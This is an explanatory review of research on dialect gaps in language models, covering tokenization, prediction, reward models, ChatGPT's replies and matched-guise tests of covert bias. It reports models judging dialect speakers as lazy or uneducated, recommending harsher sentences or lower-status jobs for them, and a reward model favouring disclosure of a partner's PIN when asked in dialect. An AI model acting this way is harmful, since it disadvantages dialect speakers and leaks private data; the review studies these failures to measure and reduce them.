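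This is slow and expensive. Multi-VALUE, which Caleb Ziems and colleagues published in 2023, is a cheaper alternative, a program that uses rules to turn Standard English into other dialects. Each rule applies a feature that linguists have documented, such as dropping *is* or using *finna* for something about to happen. The program can produce any amount of text in many dialects without needing speakers to write it.

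Lin and colleagues tested how much this omits by applying the same kind of rules to ReDial's Standard English problems. Models scored lower as more features were inserted, but even the most heavily altered problems reduced their scores less than the human rewriting did. The rules missed much of what the speakers changed. For instance, one speaker replaced an instruction to *encode* an answer with *wrap it up*, which no list of grammatical features would contain. Rule-generated text can therefore make a model look better at a dialect than it is. It can also make a model look worse, by putting more dialect features into a sentence than any speaker would.

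In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used ReDial, Multi-VALUE and ParallelAAVE, a collection of African American English tweets that people had rewritten in Standard English. Yang used these texts to measure differences between the varieties at each stage, from the tokenizer to the finished assistant.

Yang first checked whether the paired texts mean the same thing. The check used an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists are usually compared by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pairs from Multi-VALUE scored above 0.98 and the tweet pairs 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. The Multi-VALUE score is high partly because its rules change only a few words in a sentence. Yang did not run this check on ReDial, so the evidence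 that its pairs match in meaning comes from Lin and colleagues' human checkers.

### Tokens

Seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-5 and recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, produced on average seven more tokens per hundred words for the tweets in African American English than for their Standard English versions. In Yang's example, a tokenizer might keep *building* whole but split *buildin'* into *build*, *in* and an apostrophe. The difference is consistent but small, and it would add little to a user's bill.

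On Multi-VALUE text, Appalachian English, African American English and Chicano English (spoken by many Mexican Americans) took more tokens than the standard, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. Yang observes that this order loosely follows the groups' incomes in the United States, but with only five dialects that could easily be a coincidence. Another explanation is that the measure counts the tokens in the whole text, so any rule that deletes a word makes the dialect version look more efficient.

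Fewer tokens did not make a text easier to predict, either. Models predicted Singaporean and Indian English worst, although those dialects had the shortest texts. For the median Singaporean text, models gave the actual tokens about a fifth of the probability they gave the tokens of the Standard English version, compared with about a quarter for Indian English and about a third for African American English. These sentences were also generated by rules, so they are weak evidence of how people in Delhi or Singapore write, but they show that a token count alone is a poor guide to who is at a disadvantage.

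Yang then tested whether the tokenizer causes the later problems. Model vocabularies include single characters, so Yang could feed nine models the ReDial text one character at a time instead of in the usual word parts. If splitting text into word parts were to blame, this should have narrowed the gap between the varieties. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, which is no better than chance. With both methods, the models predicted the next token with less certainty in the dialect version of 93 per cent of the pairs. Yang writes in the introduction that the test narrowed the gap on the input side, but reports only inconsistent changes in the detailed results.

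So a developer can't repair a finished model by changing how its input is split into tokens. The test doesn't entirely rule out the tokenizer as a cause, though, because these models were trained on text split in the usual way. A model trained on single characters from the start might behave differently.

### Prediction

Yang ran nine base models over ReDial and found that the average pretraining penalty per token was about 0.56 nats higher for African American English than for the same problems in Standard English. The penalty is a logarithm of the token's probability, and a *nat* is the unit for natural logarithms. Since *e* to the power of 0.56 is about 1.75, the typical token in the dialect version received a probability about 1.75 times lower. If a model gave the right token a 20 per cent chance in Standard English, it would give it about 11 per cent in the dialect. The gap was between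 0.47 and 0.66 nats in every model, including the larger ones.

One would expect this of models that have seen very little of the dialect. It is probably the clearest sign in Yang's paper of the corpus's effect, although it doesn't separate the effect of filtering from that of collecting too little of the dialect.

### The gradient comparison

Yang's most striking claim is about how models learn. A text's *gradient* lists in which direction, and how strongly, to change each of a model's weights to reduce the penalty on that text. If two texts have similar gradients, a small training step on one also improves prediction of the other. One might therefore expect the two versions of a ReDial problem to have more similar gradients than two different problems.

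Yang found the opposite. After compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers, Yang calculated the cosine similarity for matched pairs and for unrelated Standard English problems. The difference between them appears as a *z-score*:

z = (mean similarity of matched pairs − mean similarity of unrelated pairs) ÷ standard deviation of unrelated pairs

A positive score would mean that shared content outweighs the difference in dialect. The mean score across models and tasks was −2.64. Yang concludes that the dialect version of a text is harder for models to learn from than an unrelated text in the standard dialect.

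The conclusion depends heavily on the unrelated pairs, whose average similarity was 0.57. That is high for texts with nothing in common, but these are all ReDial problems in the same multiple-choice format. Many share stock phrases, because every planning problem repeats the same instructions and every programming problem uses the same placeholder name for its function. Yang does not say whether the two texts in each pair came from the same kind of task. If they often did, that would raise the baseline further, and almost any change of wording would fall below it.

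Yang's own control tests point the same way. They compare Standard English problems with damaged copies of themselves.

| Compared with a Standard English problem | Mean similarity | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated Standard English problem | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | −1.06 |
| The same problem, random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 | −1.40 |
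| The same problem, 15% of characters missing | 0.36 | −2.58 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 | −2.64 |
| The same problem, random capital letters | 0.34 | −2.88 |
| The same problem, every other letter a capital | 0.29 | −3.36 |

Every altered copy scored below the unrelated problems, even the copies with only their capitalization changed. The measure evidently responds mostly to the form of the text, whatever the reason for the change. A fairer baseline would pair a Standard English problem with an unrelated problem in African American English. If those pairs had a similarity well below 0.35, then shared content would be raising the score.

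The evidence still supports a more modest finding, that more Standard English text is a poor substitute for text in the dialect. The matched pairs' similarity of 0.35 is positive, so a model that learns from a Standard English text also gets slightly better at predicting the dialect version. But it is well below 1, so much of what the model learns does not carry over.

### Wrong answers

Users are most likely to notice the difference in the answers. In late 2024 Lin and colleagues tested models from five families on ReDial, and average accuracy fell from 59.7 per cent in Standard English to 52.9 per cent in African American English. GPT-4o fell from 83.2 to 71.6 per cent, mainly because it failed at planning problems. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost only 2.6 points. Telling models to first restate the problem in Standard English improved their scores, but not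 to the usual Standard English level, and it made the responses longer and so more expensive.

Yang repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, after turning ReDial into 1,200 multiple-choice questions and correcting mistakes in it. All eight models still did worse in the dialect. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1 per cent in standard English and 88.0 per cent in the dialect, which means about a third more wrong answers. Yang's changes to the questions rule out an exact comparison with the 2024 results.

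Unfamiliar spelling explains only part of this. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the Standard English problems until the models predicted them as badly as they predicted the dialect, and the larger models still solved more of the misspelled problems than the dialect ones. Yang found the same pattern in nine smaller models. Their accuracy fell by 3.09 points on African American English, but by only 0.04 to 1.23 points with random character errors or machine translation into other languages.

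One problem included the instruction "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name. GPT-4o mistook this for a general remark and did not use the name. Unlike typing errors, which leave sentence structure intact, a dialect can express an instruction or a comparison in a way that is rare in the model's training data.

Memorisation could also play a part. ReDial's Standard English problems come from public tests, so their exact wording may have been in the models' training data. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained, word for word, a quarter of the reference answers for one summarisation test. Rewriting a familiar problem in any variety removes that advantage. But translation replaces nearly every word and reduced the models' performance only a little, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The best control would be a set of problems that people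 had reworded in Standard English, which Yang's comparison doesn't include.

### Does any one stage cause the gap?

Yang argues that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of development, including preference tuning, where the reward models tended to score standard English higher on some tasks and the dialect higher on others. But Yang trained no models and says the experiments cannot identify when the differences arise. All the measurements come from finished models, which already combine the effects of collecting, filtering and tokenizing. A higher penalty on dialect text and a lower test score may have the same cause, or one may contribute to the other.

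Settling the question would require training several models that differ in only one respect, such as the filter or the amount of dialect in the corpus, and testing them on text that dialect speakers have written. That is expensive with large models but feasible with small ones. Lin and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for other dialects, so a team working on German dialects, for example, would need its own speakers and test. Teams that build national models are well placed to run such experiments, because they choose at least part of the corpus and can usually find speakers of the country's dialects to write the test.

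## English dialects: what preference tuning rewards

Preference tuning could add to the gaps that Yang measured if raters equate Standard English with good English. Testing the finished assistant can't isolate the effect of this stage, so researchers have compared models before and after it and examined reward models directly.

### Accuracy before and after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared published versions of the same models from successive stages of training. (This is Diyi Yang; a different Yang wrote *The Dialect Tax*.) They used transcripts of a guessing game that people from the United States, India and Nigeria had played in English. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The models read each transcript up to just before the correct guess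 and had to supply the word.

The base Llama 2 model found about 5 per cent of the words and base Mistral about 8 per cent, and accuracy differed by roughly one point between countries. Supervised fine-tuning improved results for every country, but unequally. In one version of Mistral, accuracy rose by 29.3 points on the American games, 20.3 on the Nigerian and 15.2 on the Indian. In another, the gains were 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points. After all the tuning, the largest gap between countries was 17.1 points.

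Preference tuning contributed little to the 17-point gap, which comes mainly from training on example answers. It significantly improved one model, Zephyr, on the American games, but its other effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for three of the four chat models. Only Llama 2 Chat used human judgments, and its developer had not released the intermediate version needed to separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the example answers.

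The equal scores before fine-tuning also don't establish that the models understood all the players equally well. A model that gets 5 per cent right has hardly understood the task, so its scores could not reveal such a difference. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to play the game and so exposed a gap left by pretraining. The American hints may also have been easier for reasons other than dialect, because the games were different conversations.

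In a more encouraging side finding, Ryan and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved the reading comprehension of a model called Tülu in all nine languages they tested. The example answers used for fine-tuning were supposed to be in English, but 13.1 per cent were in other languages. Small amounts of dialect might help in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

### What reward models prefer

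A reward model is easier to examine than a finished assistant because researchers can give it two answers and read the scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. They took 1,843 questions from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate the questions and answers into African American English. The program changed the grammar by rule and then respelled words to reflect pronunciation.

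All 17 models became worse at picking the better answer, by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the question was in Standard English, but when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" the model preferred an answer that gave the number.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models score a reply higher when it is in the user's own variety of English. They measured this as an *effect size*, the average difference in score divided by its standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Every model scored Standard English answers higher, whichever variety the question was in. The average effect was about 0.62 for questions in Standard English and about 0.57 for questions in African American English.

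The rule-made text is a weakness because the reward models may have been penalising strange spelling as well as dialect. Speakers who checked the respelling program on social media posts rated its output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one of the translated answers contains the word *uploat*. When Mire and colleagues used texts that people had written, the models no longer generally preferred the standard. Six scored it higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no reliable preference. However, these texts were mostly tweets, scored without an accompanying question, so they were a poor imitation of a chatbot's answers.

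Yang tested ten newer reward models and found no consistent penalty for African American English. The models scored each correct answer to a ReDial problem twice, once after the Standard English version and once after the African American English version. They tended to score answers higher after the standard version for programming problems and after the dialect version for logic and planning, but showed no reliable difference for mathematics. All the effects were small, at most 0.25.

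In another test, Yang asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had the reward models score single words and word parts as answers. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher than those found only in the standard texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. This is weak evidence that the models favor the dialect, because *Calculate* would be a strange answer in any variety of English.

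The results are compatible because the experiments changed different things.

| | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | Variety of the answer | The question | All 17 models preferred the standard in rule-made text |
| Yang, whole problems | Variety of the question | The answer | Small differences that changed direction with the task |
| Yang, single words | One-word answer | The question | Dialect words scored higher |

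The dialect of the answer matters most in preference tuning. A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same question. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score for answer *y* to question *x*, training depends on the difference *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂), which stays the same if every answer's score rises by the same amount. Yang's comparison across two versions of a question can therefore pick up differences that have no effect on what the assistant learns. Mire and colleagues compare two answers to one question, which measures the score difference that tuning would use.

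But that pressure only works if the assistant produces answers in both varieties. After supervised fine-tuning on Standard English, nearly all its answers will be in Standard English, so the reward model will have few dialect answers to score down. Ryan and colleagues found a similar case when they used a reward model called Starling to score statements about 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched American public opinion (a correlation of 0.85 with a 2023 Gallup poll), but the assistant tuned with it did not reproduce that ranking. They think this is because such questions hardly came up in tuning. A reward model's preference for Standard English would matter more if developers wanted their assistant to answer in dialect, because it would push the answers back toward the standard.

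### How ChatGPT answered ten varieties

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English, from letters, text messages and social media, and had GPT-3.5 reply to them. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features, such as the missing article in the Kenyan "All I wish you is happy stay", and counted how many appeared in the messages and how many in the replies.

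| Variety | Share kept | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

(The half comes from averaging two readers' counts.)

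Most of the dialect features GPT-3.5 kept in its replies were vocabulary. For instance, it repeated the name of a Kenyan dish, *nyama choma*, after a user mentioned it. It kept more features of varieties from countries with larger populations, possibly because its training data included more text from those countries.

The British figure is misleadingly high, because nearly all the British features that survived in the replies were also grammatical in American English. Spelling is a clearer measure. About 45 per cent of the British messages had recognisably British spelling, compared with only about 5 per cent of the replies, while American spelling rose from 4 to 33 per cent. The linguist Christian Mair, whom Ugwuanyi cites, reports that ChatGPT often reverts to American English even when he asks for British. So GPT-3.5 favoured standard varieties over dialects, and it also favoured American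 English over British English, another standard variety with its own dictionaries, schools and publishers.

Fleisig and colleagues then had native speakers of each variety rate replies on five-point scales. The raters found replies to the other eight varieties 19 per cent more stereotyping, 25 per cent more demeaning, 15 per cent more condescending and 9 per cent worse at understanding the message than replies to the two standard varieties. However, replies to African American English were rated no more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. The raters, at least 11 for each variety, came from an online platform whose members live mostly in Europe and North America, so speakers in Lagos or Kingston might have judged differently.

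The result that other researchers most often repeat, that GPT-4 stereotyped more than GPT-3.5, comes from a test in which both models had to imitate the style of the message. GPT-3.5's imitations showed 9 per cent more stereotyping and 6 per cent less comprehension than its ordinary replies. Compared with GPT-3.5's imitations, GPT-4's showed 10 per cent better comprehension and raters found them warmer, but they also showed 18 per cent more stereotyping. That increase was 39 per cent for the standard varieties and 14 per cent for the others. Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4's ordinary replies, so their results can't show whether those also stereotyped more than GPT-3.5's.

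Speakers disagreed about the chatbot's imitations of their dialects. A Nigerian was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me". A Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply slightly cringeworthy, and an African American English speaker was disturbed by the idea of a chatbot using the dialect at all.

### Judging the speaker

A model can also write politely to dialect speakers while making decisions that disadvantage them because of their dialect. Linguists detect such bias in people with a *matched-guise* test, in which listeners hear similar content in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. If the content is the same, a difference in ratings must come from the way of speaking. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) recounts a real-life version, a 1999 American experiment in which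 one person telephoned landlords in three dialects and got fewer viewings in mainly white areas when using African American or Chicano English.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method for 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with Standard English translations. They also used tweets in each variety that did not match in meaning, because people who speak differently often write about different things. They put each tweet into a sentence like "a person who says this tends to be …" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For matched tweets, the association between an adjective and the dialect is

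association = average of log [P(adjective | dialect tweet) ÷ P(adjective | standard tweet)]

A positive number means that the model finds the adjective more likely after the dialect tweet. The sentences never mention race.

The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models associated most strongly with African American English included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. When psychologists asked American students to describe African Americans in 1933, these words were among the most common choices. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the models gave much more positive adjectives.

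The models were less likely to match dialect speakers to any of 84 occupations, and the jobs they linked most strongly with the dialect, such as cook, soldier and guard, tended to have less prestige. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time after a dialect tweet and 62.1 per cent after a standard one. When the defendant had committed murder and the choice was between life imprisonment and death, they chose death 27.7 per cent of the time after a dialect tweet and 22.8 per cent after a standard one. Employers do use software to screen applicants' writing, although no court would try anyone on a tweet alone.

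Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the top adjectives each model associated with a group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named African Americans, but the change for dialect speakers, from −1.15 to −1.03, was not significant. They concluded that human feedback had hidden the prejudice without removing it. But the two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't rule out other causes.

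### What researchers have found since

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran the more controlled experiment. They tuned Llama 3 8B themselves, using DPO and two other methods with data about helpful and harmless answers, and applied Hofmann and colleagues' test before and after. None of the methods changed the covert associations much. When they first fine-tuned the model on example answers, DPO shifted its associations with personality traits less than a third as much, so this supervised fine-tuning seems to have made those associations harder to change. Together with Ryan and colleagues' results, this suggests that supervised fine-tuning matters at least as much as the preference tuning that follows it.

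Barnhart and colleagues' results do not fully match the earlier findings of prejudice. Llama 3 associated both very good and very bad traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. The traits it associated with African Americans when they were named directly were negative on average, though this measurement was unreliable because there are few racial terms to test. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3, which had much more tuning, linked extreme traits less strongly with the dialect, but linked most traits more strongly with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues point out that their preference data was never designed to address dialect, so its failure to remove the bias is not very surprising.

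Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three tuned models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a standard and a dialect version, on 12 traits from 1 to 5. Given one tweet at a time, the models rated the standard versions as more articulate, with effects between 0.59 and 0.69. Most differences grew when the models rated both versions together, as a program ranking job applicants might. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52 per cent larger. Training a Llama model to give both versions the same rating reduced the differences for about half of the traits and increased them for others.

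Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the differences, particularly when the tweets appeared together. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who had found that models responded more favorably when the prejudice would be overt. But Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked for a rating of the text. Developers can train a model to avoid insulting Black people without addressing its tendency to rate their dialect as unsophisticated. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) also reports more bias when prompts identified people as dialect speakers than when they only used dialect.

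None of this separates race from prestige, since African American English differs from the standard in both. Abdullah and Orji tried to separate them by adding two varieties from the same country. Standard Nigerian English has the backing of schools and offices, while Nigerian Pidgin is widely spoken but often dismissed as broken English. Abdullah and Orji gave ten models 260 sentences in all four varieties and asked them to judge the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

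All ten models linked Pidgin and African American English with worse adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst. Standard Nigerian English did better than the American standard when the models judged tenants, but it did less well when they judged neighbours and roommates. So prestige helped in the most formal situation but stopped helping as the relationship became more personal. A language model produced the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, but they may still exaggerate how the varieties differ.

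### The register of the answers

The evidence about which dialect models answer in is stronger than the evidence about why. Fleisig and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 answered in something close to Standard American English whatever dialect the prompt used, and Mire and colleagues' reward models would reward such an answer. But these experiments did not compare the dialect of a model's replies before and after preference tuning, as Ryan and colleagues did for accuracy. Such a comparison would take few resources with open models, but it would have to count dialect features, as Fleisig and colleagues did, because a test that only marks answers right or wrong does not measure their dialect.

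Register is also part of the default voice. Some speakers of the standard varieties told Fleisig and colleagues that the replies to them were "very formal" or "somewhat stilted", so the model was not just writing the way educated Americans talk. When GPT-3.5 imitated the messages, raters found its replies 14 per cent less formal, so it could write more casually than it did by default.

People disagree about where this formal style comes from, and the dispute centers on *delve*, a word ChatGPT became known for overusing. A 2024 article in *The Guardian* suggested that ChatGPT picked it up from examples and judgments supplied by workers in Africa, where the word was said to be common in business English. Ugwuanyi checked a large corpus of online news and found that *delve into* was most frequent in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, and less frequent in Nigeria and Ghana. Its overall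 frequency rose from at most 1.69 per million words before 2023 to 4.68 in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Ugwuanyi thinks that models may be amplifying a style already found in formal writing. This evidence weakens the African explanation but doesn't disprove it, because the corpus contains news articles, not the raters' own writing.

Whatever its source, the style can harm people who already wrote that way. When the investor Paul Graham said in 2024 that *delve* in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. Many had learned English largely from books, and readers now suspected them of using AI because they wrote formal English well.

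Developers should not necessarily make assistants answer in the user's dialect. Fleisig and colleagues' raters found replies to non-American varieties about 10 per cent more respectful on average, possibly because the replies were in a standard variety. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American English speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used the standard variety. People can want a formal answer from a machine for the same reasons they want one from a bank. When raters only mark the better answer, their preference for a variety is mixed with their judgment of helpfulness. Developers could separate the two by also asking dialect speakers which variety they want.

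## German dialects and Dutch Straattaal: what models understand and how they judge speakers

Verena Blaschke and colleagues surveyed 327 German dialect speakers in seven European countries about language technology. They found more demand for tools that understand dialect than for tools that produce it, and more interest in speech than in writing, as Platzgummer and colleagues report. German dialects differ from the standard in prestige but not in the race of their speakers, so tests on German also help to separate prestige from race as explanations for how models judge speakers, which is hard to do with African American English.

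### Words from the Mainz dictionary

The dialect of Mainz, a city on the Rhine, reaches German national television once a year, in carnival speeches. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know its vocabulary in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*. They scanned a 1966 dictionary and extracted 2,351 words with definitions in Standard German. *Schimmes*, for example, means hunger, and *Aaweiderworschd*, literally "worker's sausage", is a pickled cucumber.

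They kept 500 words for training and adjustments and used the other 1,851 to test 12 open models. In the first task, the models had to define a dialect word, and Llama-3.3 70B judged whether the answer matched the dictionary. The models were right 4.2 per cent of the time on average, and the best, Llama-3.3 70B itself, reached 6.3 per cent. With words from an English dictionary, they averaged 86.9 per cent. In the second task, the models received the definition and had to supply the dialect word. They averaged 0.56 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent in English.

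Adding examples or rules to the prompt improved the definitions slightly. Llama-3.3 70B rose to 9.2 per cent with 50 solved examples with similar spelling, and to 8.4 per cent with a list of sound and spelling rules that another model had derived from the training words. Neither reliably improved its ability to produce dialect words. Leo-HessianAI, which its developers had trained further on German text, defined only 4.8 per cent of the words correctly. The extra German text gave it no visible advantage, but it was built on an older version of Llama, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that text.

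These scores probably understate how well the models understand Mainz speech. A dialect dictionary concentrates on words that differ from the standard, whereas any German reader would recognise much of an ordinary dialect sentence. The test also presented each word without a sentence around it. The dialect has been losing its distinctive words since 1966, and Bui and colleagues did not test people in Mainz, so it is unclear how many of the words a speaker today could define. A comparison with Standard German would also have been more informative than one with English, the language these models handle best.

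### Writing Bavarian

Bavarian has many more speakers than the Mainz dialect and its own edition of Wikipedia. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) needed a model that could write 1,500 questions and answers in Bavarian. They asked several models for a sentence in the dialect, and only EuroLLM-9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote anything that sounded natural. Most of the others produced gibberish.

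EuroLLM-9B was too slow on the researchers' computers, so they used GPT-4o-mini. Its Bavarian was much worse over the whole task than in single sentences. In a sample of 100 pairs, 70 per cent of the questions and 6 per cent of the answers were in Standard German. Much of the rest was colloquial German with an occasional dialect word. Asked whether the beer was cold, one imaginary speaker replied "Es steht's im Kühlschrank", which was supposed to mean that it was in the fridge but means "you are all in the fridge". The Bavarian set repeatedly used stereotypically Bavarian words, such as those for beer, pretzels, meat loaf and traditional inns, which never appeared in the Standard German set that the model wrote for the same purpose.

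Winkler and colleagues then asked 76 dialect speakers to rate ten answers from 0 to 3. The nine written by GPT-4o-mini averaged 1.1 for how much they sounded like dialect and 1.4 for whether the raters would say such a thing themselves. The tenth, translated by a native speaker, scored 2.5 and 1.8.

Even the human answer therefore differed somewhat from what many of the raters would say. Bavarian varies a good deal from place to place, so people from the translator's own region rated the answer higher. Developers who wanted a model to write Bavarian would have to decide whose Bavarian it should write, which is Haugen's problem of selection on a smaller scale.

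The models in this experiment were small or dated from 2024, and the Mainz test also did not include the strongest commercial models. Newer models may write much better Bavarian.

### Does spelling explain the low scores?

When a dialect has no official spelling, people write the same word in many ways. *Saar-Voice* (2026), a collection of speech from Saarbrücken, lists *gebbd*, *gebd*, *gäbd*, *gebbt* and *gäbt* as spellings of a single verb form, and *Zeidung*, *Tseidung* and *Dsaidung* for "newspaper". One person may use several of them. Each spelling is rarer than the word itself, so a model that already has little text to learn from has even fewer examples of each form. The tokenizer may also split these spellings differently, which hides what they have in common.

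In *Make Every Letter Count*, Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025) measured spelling variation in the Bavarian Wikipedia, which encourages contributors to spell words as they see fit. For each of 10,000 German words, they selected the ten Bavarian words with the most similar spelling, and native speakers marked which of these were translations. German words with a direct translation had 2.6 Bavarian spellings on average. The spellings of *zweisprachig* ("bilingual") included *zwaasprochig* and *zwaspråchig*.

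Nine models then labelled each of the 100,000 pairs as a translation, an inflected form of one, or neither. Litschko and colleagues scored them with a measure that penalises both missed and false matches and weights each label equally. A perfect score is 1. The best model, Mistral-123B, scored 0.57, and the others scored between 0.33 and 0.50. Answering "neither" every time would have scored 0.30. These Bavarian words all resembled German ones, so the models had trouble even where a German reader could often guess. But they struggled most to tell translations from inflected forms, which depends more on grammar than on recognising spellings.

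Evidence from other languages also points to spelling. In *Dialect Matters* (2026), speech recognition for varieties of Indian languages made more errors where more of the words in the transcripts occurred only once, which can be a sign of inconsistent spelling but also of a richer vocabulary. Some of the errors may also come from the scoring, because a word recognized correctly but spelled differently from the transcript would count as an error. The second task of the Mainz test has the same weakness, because it accepted only the dictionary's spelling, although people in Mainz spell even the name of their dialect as both *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*.

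*Variation is the Norm* (2026) describes a better way to isolate the effect, using Luxembourgish. The researchers collected the spellings people use and how often each occurs, then substituted them into test texts written in the official spelling. Vocabulary and grammar stay the same, so any difference in a model's results must come from spelling. The method would work for other languages if researchers had enough dialect text to collect the variants.

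For Mainz, missing vocabulary is probably the larger problem. Spelling rules raised accuracy by only two points, and no such rule would lead from *Schimmes* to *Hunger*, the Standard German word. The test had 1,851 words, so chance could shift a model's score by about one percentage point. That is too little to explain the gap with English, but enough to change the ranking of the models. Smaller tests are even less reliable. On a set of 250 words, Microsoft's Phi-4 came first with 9.6 per cent, but on the full test it came third with 5.4 per cent. The Bavarian survey is weaker than either test because it included only one answer from a human.

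### South Tyrol: many speakers, little text

South Tyrolean German is thriving, but its approximately 300,000 speakers write it mostly in private messages and on social networks, so developers have almost no text to collect. Italy annexed South Tyrol in 1919 and suppressed German under Fascism, but German has since gained equal legal status with Italian. Platzgummer and colleagues therefore attribute the dialect's absence from language technology less to political exclusion than to how developers catalogue and collect text.

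A search for German dialects in OPUS, a large public collection of translated texts, found that the biggest Bavarian resource contains 156,237 words, about as many as two novels, for a group of dialects with some 15 million speakers. It found nothing for Upper Saxon and East Franconian, which have nearly seven million speakers between them. Because South Tyrolean has no language code, the catalogue does not show how much of the Bavarian text, if any, comes from South Tyrol. The large multilingual tests of language models leave out both South Tyrolean and Bavarian, although a few specialised collections include them. When Platzgummer asked several chatbots "Versteasch du mi?" ("Do you understand me?"), they answered that they did, but no one has measured how well they understand.

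Speech technology offers a more hopeful example. Ducceschi and Franzini, whose work Platzgummer and colleagues describe, further trained OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to turn spoken South Tyrolean into Standard German subtitles. The *word error rate*, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the correct text, fell from 56 to 12 per cent. Writing the subtitles in Standard German also avoids having to decide how to spell the dialect. The speakers in Blaschke's survey wanted something similar, a machine that understands them when they talk. Platzgummer and colleagues expect most South Tyroleans to use Standard German with chatbots, and they consider any threat to the dialect remote for now.

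### Which writer gets the better job?

Minh Duc Bui, who led the Mainz study, had earlier worked with another group on a 2025 study of how models judge dialect speakers. More than 40 per cent of Germans speak a dialect, and the study cites research that found dialect speakers earn less than speakers of the standard. The group paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven varieties, from Bavarian to North Frisian (which linguists usually consider a separate language), with Standard German translations. From surveys of German attitudes, they chose six traits that people associate with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, temperamental, rural, uneducated and, the only positive one, friendly.

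They adapted the matched-guise method by showing ten models both texts at once, as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B". In the association task, a model had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five adjectives fitted the stereotype of dialect speakers and five meant the opposite. The score was

bias = (stereotyped adjectives given to the dialect writer ÷ all adjectives given to the dialect writer) + (opposite adjectives given to the standard writer ÷ all adjectives given to the standard writer) − 1

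A score of 1 means the model always followed the stereotype, 0 means it showed no pattern, and −1 means it always did the reverse. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for *uneducated*. Dialect speakers are also stereotyped as friendly, but in nine of the 14 significant results for that trait, the models gave the unfriendly adjectives to the dialect writer.

In the decision task, the models wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as which writer to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to a stall for farmworkers, or who should live among skyscrapers and who among open fields. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for education, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job requiring less education about 19 times out of 20. This time the models also reproduced the stereotype that dialect speakers are friendly, as when they matched the writers with a chatty or a distant colleague.

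The models were usually more biased when told that one person writes in a dialect than when shown the texts. In the decision task, the two approaches differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and telling the models had the stronger effect in 88 per cent of those. In all 22 significant comparisons of decisions based on dialect text, larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Bui and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more about the stereotypes.

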